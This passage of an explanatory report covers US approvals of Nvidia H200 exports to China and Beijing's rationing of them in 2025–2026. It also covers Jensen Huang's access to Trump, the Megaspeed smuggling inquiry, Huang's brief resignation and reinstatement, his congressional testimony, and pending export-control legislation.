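The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the first two figures, and Cameron gives the H200 total. BIS approved about a quarter of what the companies requested, but the licensed H200s alone were nearly three times the number of AI chips that American officials expected Huawei to make in 2025.

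Some of the buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to China's military. The licences included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Together, these made up 31% of the total. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the share called into question whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed national security. He spoke of chips "shipped" to those companies, but the figures are for approvals. The department replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements.

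Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

Few of these chips reached China. By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten companies to buy the H200, but none had received any. Kessler told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were "very few". By then Beijing was the main obstacle. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that it planned to make companies apply to buy the chips, stating how many they wanted and why. Analysts quoted in The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia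 H200* (2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working towards self-sufficiency.

The deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had an American licence for up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Reuters later reported that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Even if all ten cleared buyers had done so, the total would be about a sixth of the H200s licensed. In November 2026, H200s were piling up in Hong Kong because they lacked Chinese approval, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them to China.

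Beijing's rationing counts against Sacks and Huang's theory, because a government that admits chips a few thousand at a time is plainly guarding against dependence on them. The rationing also means that the harm opponents feared has so far been much smaller than the licence totals suggest, although Chinese companies can still use licensed chips in data centres abroad.

### The quarrel among Trump's allies

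The loudest hostility to Huang came from Trump's own side. In Transformer's *Not everyone's happy about Jensen Huang's direct line to Trump*, five mostly anonymous sources, including a White House official, described him as heavy-handed and prone to going over the heads of senior officials. One Republican operative said Huang was "in the building constantly" and described tension between Huang and Sacks on one side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and, to some degree, Lutnick on the other.

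Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, spoke on the record and called Huang "an agent of influence" for the Chinese Communist Party. There is no evidence that Huang is a foreign agent, and Bannon himself distinguishes between the two terms. Huang had made the quarrel worse in September 2025 by saying on a podcast that being a "China hawk" was "a badge of shame", when Trump had campaigned as something close to one. Transformer notes that its sources had their own motives, including distrust of the AI industry and jealousy of Huang's access.

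One source also said that Huang had used Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq to please the Trump family. 1789 Capital, Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm, held a stake in Groq, a chip start-up. The deal came in late December 2025, after the H200 approval. Groq also had technology and engineers that Nvidia could use. Another quotation in Transformer suggests that the president probably did not know about the investment.

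In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks's policies stood to benefit his associates and his own portfolio. It counted 708 technology investments among his holdings, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. White House ethics waivers had allowed him to work on AI and cryptocurrency while he still had some of these interests. Sacks called the accusations false and said his team had rebutted them in detail before publication. His spokesperson said he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. The waivers are a stronger defense against legal objections than political ones, since Sacks was still making policy for an industry he had invested in.

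Asked about Huang's influence, White House spokesman Kush Desai told Transformer that Trump keeps "open lines of communication with global business leaders". Desai said the only special interest that ultimately sways Trump is "the best interest of the American people".

### Huang's influence and the other explanations

The timing suggests that Huang's access mattered. Three times in 2025, the government acted in Nvidia's favour within five days of his meeting Trump. It promised H20 licences, then began issuing them, and later approved the H200. The licences issued in August are the strongest evidence, because the policy had already changed and only the paperwork was stuck. A White House official told Transformer that direct access to the president can reduce the usual lobbying to what the article called "somewhere between an afterthought and a formality".

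But Huang saw or spoke to Trump so often that a conversation would have preceded almost any decision. In June 2026 he said that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night" (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). Meetings that led to nothing also get less attention.

Sacks's own views make it hard to give Nvidia all the credit for the policy changes. He already opposed heavy regulation of AI when he joined the government, and a Trump White House needed little persuasion to repeal a Biden rule. Huang may have given him arguments and market figures, but their agreement does not show who convinced whom. One of Transformer's industry sources thought that by December Huang no longer needed to press Trump on the H200, because the people around the president already agreed with Huang. If Huang had persuaded them over time, that would still be influence, though slower than a deal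 struck in one meeting.

Trade with Beijing explains some of the same decisions. Lutnick linked the H20 decision to magnets, and Trump announced the H200 approval by saying he had told Xi about it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip", according to Shepardson and Freifeld. The Commerce Department's restraint also went well beyond anything Nvidia needed. By then, the department had not added a Chinese company to one of its export control lists since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

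Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 shows how the two motives mixed. Huang was not on the original passenger list, and had discussed with Trump how Nvidia's presence might draw unwanted scrutiny. A person familiar with the events told Semafor that Trump read reports of Huang's absence and phoned to ask him to come, and that Huang flew to Alaska to join Air Force One. Trump seems to have been using Huang, at least on that trip. A former Taiwanese legislator said in another Semafor report that Trump wanted him at the table as a bargaining chip.

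Nvidia also lost some fights. Huang wanted to sell China a reduced version of Blackwell, but senior advisers, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, reportedly talked Trump out of raising it with Xi in October 2025. Huang was still discussing Blackwell sales to China as a hypothetical in December 2026. Sacks could not stop the House Foreign Affairs Committee from advancing the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, by a vote of 42 to 2 according to Roll Call (2026). The Blackwell refusal is the best evidence that Huang's influence had limits, because he had the same access to Trump that autumn as he had in July and December. He got his way on older chips, where Sacks agreed with him and a trade deal gave Trump his own reason to agree, but Trump's senior advisers opposed selling the newest ones.

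## October to December 2026: the Megaspeed inquiry, Huang's resignation and return, and his testimony

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was a large customer of Nvidia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to press reports cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). American investigators suspect it of smuggling chips into China.

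On 12 November 2026 Huang resigned over an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspected the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump intervened. In the first week of December Huang answered questions in the House and the Senate, including some about how he deals with the president.

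### The inquiry and its transfer

The Commerce and Justice departments gave their version of the Megaspeed case in a joint statement, which the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November. They said they wanted to address inaccurate reporting but did not say which reports. The table combines their dates with those from Singapore and the press.

| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
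| 2024 | BIS opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | Both departments |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs begin their own | Singapore's government |
| May 2025 | BIS asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed | Both departments |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; American and Singaporean officers inspect the company | Both departments |
| August 2025 | Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, emails the investigators | Unnamed officials |
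| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help | Singapore's government |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department takes over the case | Both departments confirm the transfer; unnamed officials date it |
| February 2026 | Singapore's police find too little evidence to charge Megaspeed's then chief executive, but warn her for giving them inaccurate information | Singapore's government |

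The New York Times reported Teter's emails on 9 November, in an article that Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes at length. Teter told the agents that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents were alarmed that Nvidia's lawyer had invoked their boss. The contact itself was not unusual, since companies often talk to investigators about matters that involve them, and Nvidia had received a request for records three months earlier.

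The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails to Kessler. Kessler told them to keep following procedure strictly, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*. Some officials still thought Teter's contact with the agents had broken procedure and could taint the case. They told the Times that the government moved the case to the Justice Department to protect it.

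All of this comes from people the Times did not name, and the joint statement does not mention the emails. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department as saying officially that it had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had acted "strictly by the book". *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), from the small outlet YAC News, went further and reported that Teter had phoned Kessler and that investigators then had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler. If so, Kessler, who decided Nvidia's export licences, also controlled what his agents could ask the company.

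Commerce's work on the Megaspeed inquiry stopped, but the case continued as a criminal investigation under a department that can prosecute, so the headlines about a "halted" inquiry are misleading. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed two months before Teter wrote, so he cannot have been trying to keep it as a customer. He may have wanted to learn how exposed Nvidia itself was, though the Times could not establish why he got in touch.

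There are better grounds for asking whether the government was slow. Singapore says it received "limited information or assistance" from the Justice Department and the FBI. CBS News alleged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and a senior official had repeatedly blocked scrutiny of foreign companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick called the allegation "fake news", but Trump had already said, while defending him, that "he might have delayed it".

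The government has not announced any charges against Megaspeed. The company says it takes its export obligations "extremely seriously" and has hired an American law firm to count its processors. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that an unnamed Justice Department official told Newsweek the department had nothing to suggest that either Huang or Nvidia had broken the law. The official spoke while the investigation of Megaspeed was still open, so the remark describes the evidence so far and does not formally clear anyone.

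### What Trump is said to have known

The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials briefed Trump on the relationship in October 2025. The Times also reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio oversaw a highly classified memo on the subject, which went to senior officials before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026. Rubio then reportedly briefed the president in person during a refuelling stop in Alaska, where Huang joined Air Force One at Trump's invitation. One source gave CNN the same account of the Alaska briefing.

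Asked on 9 November whether he had known at the time of the trip, Trump said, "No, I didn't hear about it then." The government has not released the memo.

The October date matters more for chip policy than the May date. If it is right, Trump had heard the warning about two months before he approved H200 sales to China, and he kept dealing with Huang directly. But the October date is less well supported, because only the May briefing has been corroborated by a second news organisation.

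### Eleven days out of office

Trump called Huang twice while he was out of the job. Vice President JD Vance offered to make administration officials available to give Nvidia's board assurances about Huang's return. Huang disclosed the calls and the offer to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

White House communications director Steven Cheung told Newsweek that Trump was "totally involved", explaining, "We have to protect our geniuses". Trump repeated the argument on Fox News on 4 December, saying that the country doesn't have many brilliant people. He added that he had seen nothing criminal in Huang's Senate testimony, a remark he made during an ongoing Justice Department investigation into one of Nvidia's former customers.

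Other people had been pressing Trump to act. CNA's *Inside the 'war room' that lobbied Donald Trump* (2026) describes a campaign to bring Huang back and reports that his return surprised even Nvidia's most senior executives. Their surprise makes it unlikely that the company's regular lobbying team ran the campaign.

The decision belonged to the board, and there is no public evidence that anyone in the government threatened it or promised it anything. But Nvidia needs the administration's permission for some of its most valuable exports, and its directors would have known that when the vice president offered to put officials on the phone.

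### What Huang told Congress about his access

On 4 November, before Huang resigned, three Republican committee chairmen asked him to attend a closed briefing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China interviewed him for nearly 12 hours on 1 December and released the transcript three days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) states that he was under oath, which confirms Novaknown's claim.

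Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration. He said other Nvidia employees were generally present when he met either man in person, but not when Trump phoned. He usually left wherever he was to take those calls alone. These details come from Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*.

There may be little written record of Huang's contacts with Trump and Lutnick. Huang said he rarely texted with Trump and never emailed him. "On a routine basis, I remove messages," he told the investigators, and he acknowledged changing the settings for some of them. He could not recall whether he had deleted messages to or from Trump or Lutnick. Routine deletion is common and is not evidence that he was hiding anything, but it leaves investigators dependent on the government's copies. Federal law requires cabinet secretaries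 such as Lutnick to keep messages about official business.

Huang said that before the Megaspeed affair became public, he had spoken to Trump a handful of times over a year, generally by phone. That is hard to reconcile with the public record. In 2025 alone, he was with Trump in person five times: at the White House in January, in Riyadh in May, and again in July, August and December. Phone calls would add to that total, and in June 2026 Huang had described Trump phoning him in the middle of the night.

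The two accounts could both be true, because Huang gave no number in June and a few late calls would make that remark true. He had reason to overstate the contact in June, when he was talking up his friendship with the president, and to understate it in December, when he was answering investigators who suspected the friendship was too close. The sworn figure is probably low, but the June remark is too vague to provide a better one.

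A low number of conversations with Trump helps Huang less than it might seem to. Three of their 2025 meetings came within days of a decision in Nvidia's favour, and the less often the two men talked, the harder that is to attribute to chance.

Huang's own conversations are also only part of Nvidia's access. He testified that he relied on Teter to deal with government agencies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Huang said he met Lutnick a handful of times a year, while CBS News' sources said Teter talked to officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

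Investigators also asked whether anyone in China had used Huang to influence Trump. He acknowledged direct contact with senior Chinese officials but denied that they had asked him to oppose tighter controls or to lobby for H200 or Blackwell sales. Asked whether the former Megaspeed executive had ever made such a request, he answered, "Absolutely not, sir." He also denied talking to her about his conversations with Trump. No public evidence contradicts him, and Nvidia had its own commercial reasons to want those sales.

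Huang said he did not know who at the White House had asked for the ballroom gift, only that it was not Trump.

NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports a count that the committee also published, along with 122 instances of "I don't know". Together, they average about one per page of the 253-page transcript. Huang could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it. The chief executive of a company this size might not know the sales figure offhand. His inability to say why the sales stopped is harder to excuse, since he had almost four weeks to prepare and Megaspeed was the reason for the interview.

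Huang conceded to the Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", though he attributed the problem to firms that buy from Nvidia's customers. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a claim that suited a company arguing for looser controls. Three days before he testified, Nvidia announced larger export control and national security programmes, as Dille (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*. Huang told senators about new compliance posts and a technology called Fleet Intelligence, which helps check where a chip is. He admitted that some customers and countries might refuse it.

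### The White House's guidance to Huang's lawyers

The transcript also showed that White House officials had exchanged emails and phone calls with Huang's lawyers before he testified, Politico reported on 4 December, as quoted in Political Wire's *White House Lawyers Provided 'Guidance' to Huang's Team* (2026). The lawyers handed over the correspondence after lawmakers asked about the "guidance" they had received, according to The News International's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang received White House guidance ahead of congressional testimony* (2026).

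The White House was suspected of trying to limit what Huang could say by invoking executive privilege, a president's right to keep certain communications confidential. On the morning of the interview, a White House official told CNN that the White House "did not direct Jensen to assert executive privilege". A Justice Department spokesperson said the administration had not told Huang to hold back about his conversations with Trump. Both statements appear in *Trump leaves Nvidia CEO twisting in legal jeopardy with sudden rug pull* (Edwards, 2026).

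The emails do not prove those denials false, because guidance may not amount to a direction. Huang also described in detail at least one negotiation with Trump, over the government's share of H200 sales. But the contact means the administration was advising a witness in an inquiry that partly concerned its own conduct.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the defence bill

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, after Trump approved the H200. As introduced, the bill would give Congress 30 days to review a licence for advanced chips and let it block the sale by joint resolution, much as it can with large arms sales. Because a president can veto such a resolution, the bill would be better at delaying and exposing sales than at stopping them.

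Huang and David Sacks opposed the bill, but Mast's committee approved it in January 2026. In July 2026, lawmakers added it to the fiscal 2027 NDAA, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). By late September, Mills reports, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the bill's limits on China. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the pursuit of profit could override national security.

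Nvidia's lobbying disclosures list the bill but not the company's position on it. Mills reports that position, though for a minor AI news site. The choice of target makes sense because negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill a year earlier, after the White House publicly opposed it.

This time the politics are less favourable to Nvidia. When the transcript was released, Mast and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the China committee, used it to demand export control legislation before the end of the year. At the Senate hearing Katie Britt, a Republican, called Huang's case for selling older chips to China "totally unacceptable". But on 3 December lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval for stricter controls, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). So Trump, one of Huang's two main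 contacts in the administration, could still decide what goes into the bill.

### A new rule, a possible stake and more hearings

The administration has meanwhile tightened one control itself. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced AI chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule covers Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips rented abroad, which earlier controls had left open. It took effect while Huang was out of office, but his absence is unlikely to explain it, because such rules usually take longer than a week to write.

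Trump has also talked about the government taking a stake in Nvidia. The government already claims 25% of the company's H200 sales to China. Owning shares would give it a financial interest in the rest of Nvidia's sales, including exports that its officials have to approve or refuse.

Democrats opened a separate investigation on the day Huang resigned. The senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees are examining the administration's recent dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. As members of the minority, they cannot issue subpoenas on their own, but Democrats who become committee chairs in January will be able to. The party has promised to use its new majority for aggressive oversight of Huang, according to a Politico passage quoted in Sundance's *Congress Vows to Go to War Against Nvidia and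 Jensen Huang* (2026).

Some Republicans also want to go further. Senator Pete Ricketts told Huang that he did not believe a word he said, and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors over what they knew about Huang's departure and return.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, called for Lutnick's impeachment on 3 December. Lutnick is due to testify next, in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and the committee has authorised its chairman, Tim Scott, to subpoena him if he does not appear. Senators can ask him how many times he met Huang, whether he kept their messages, and what Kessler told Teter in the summer of 2025.
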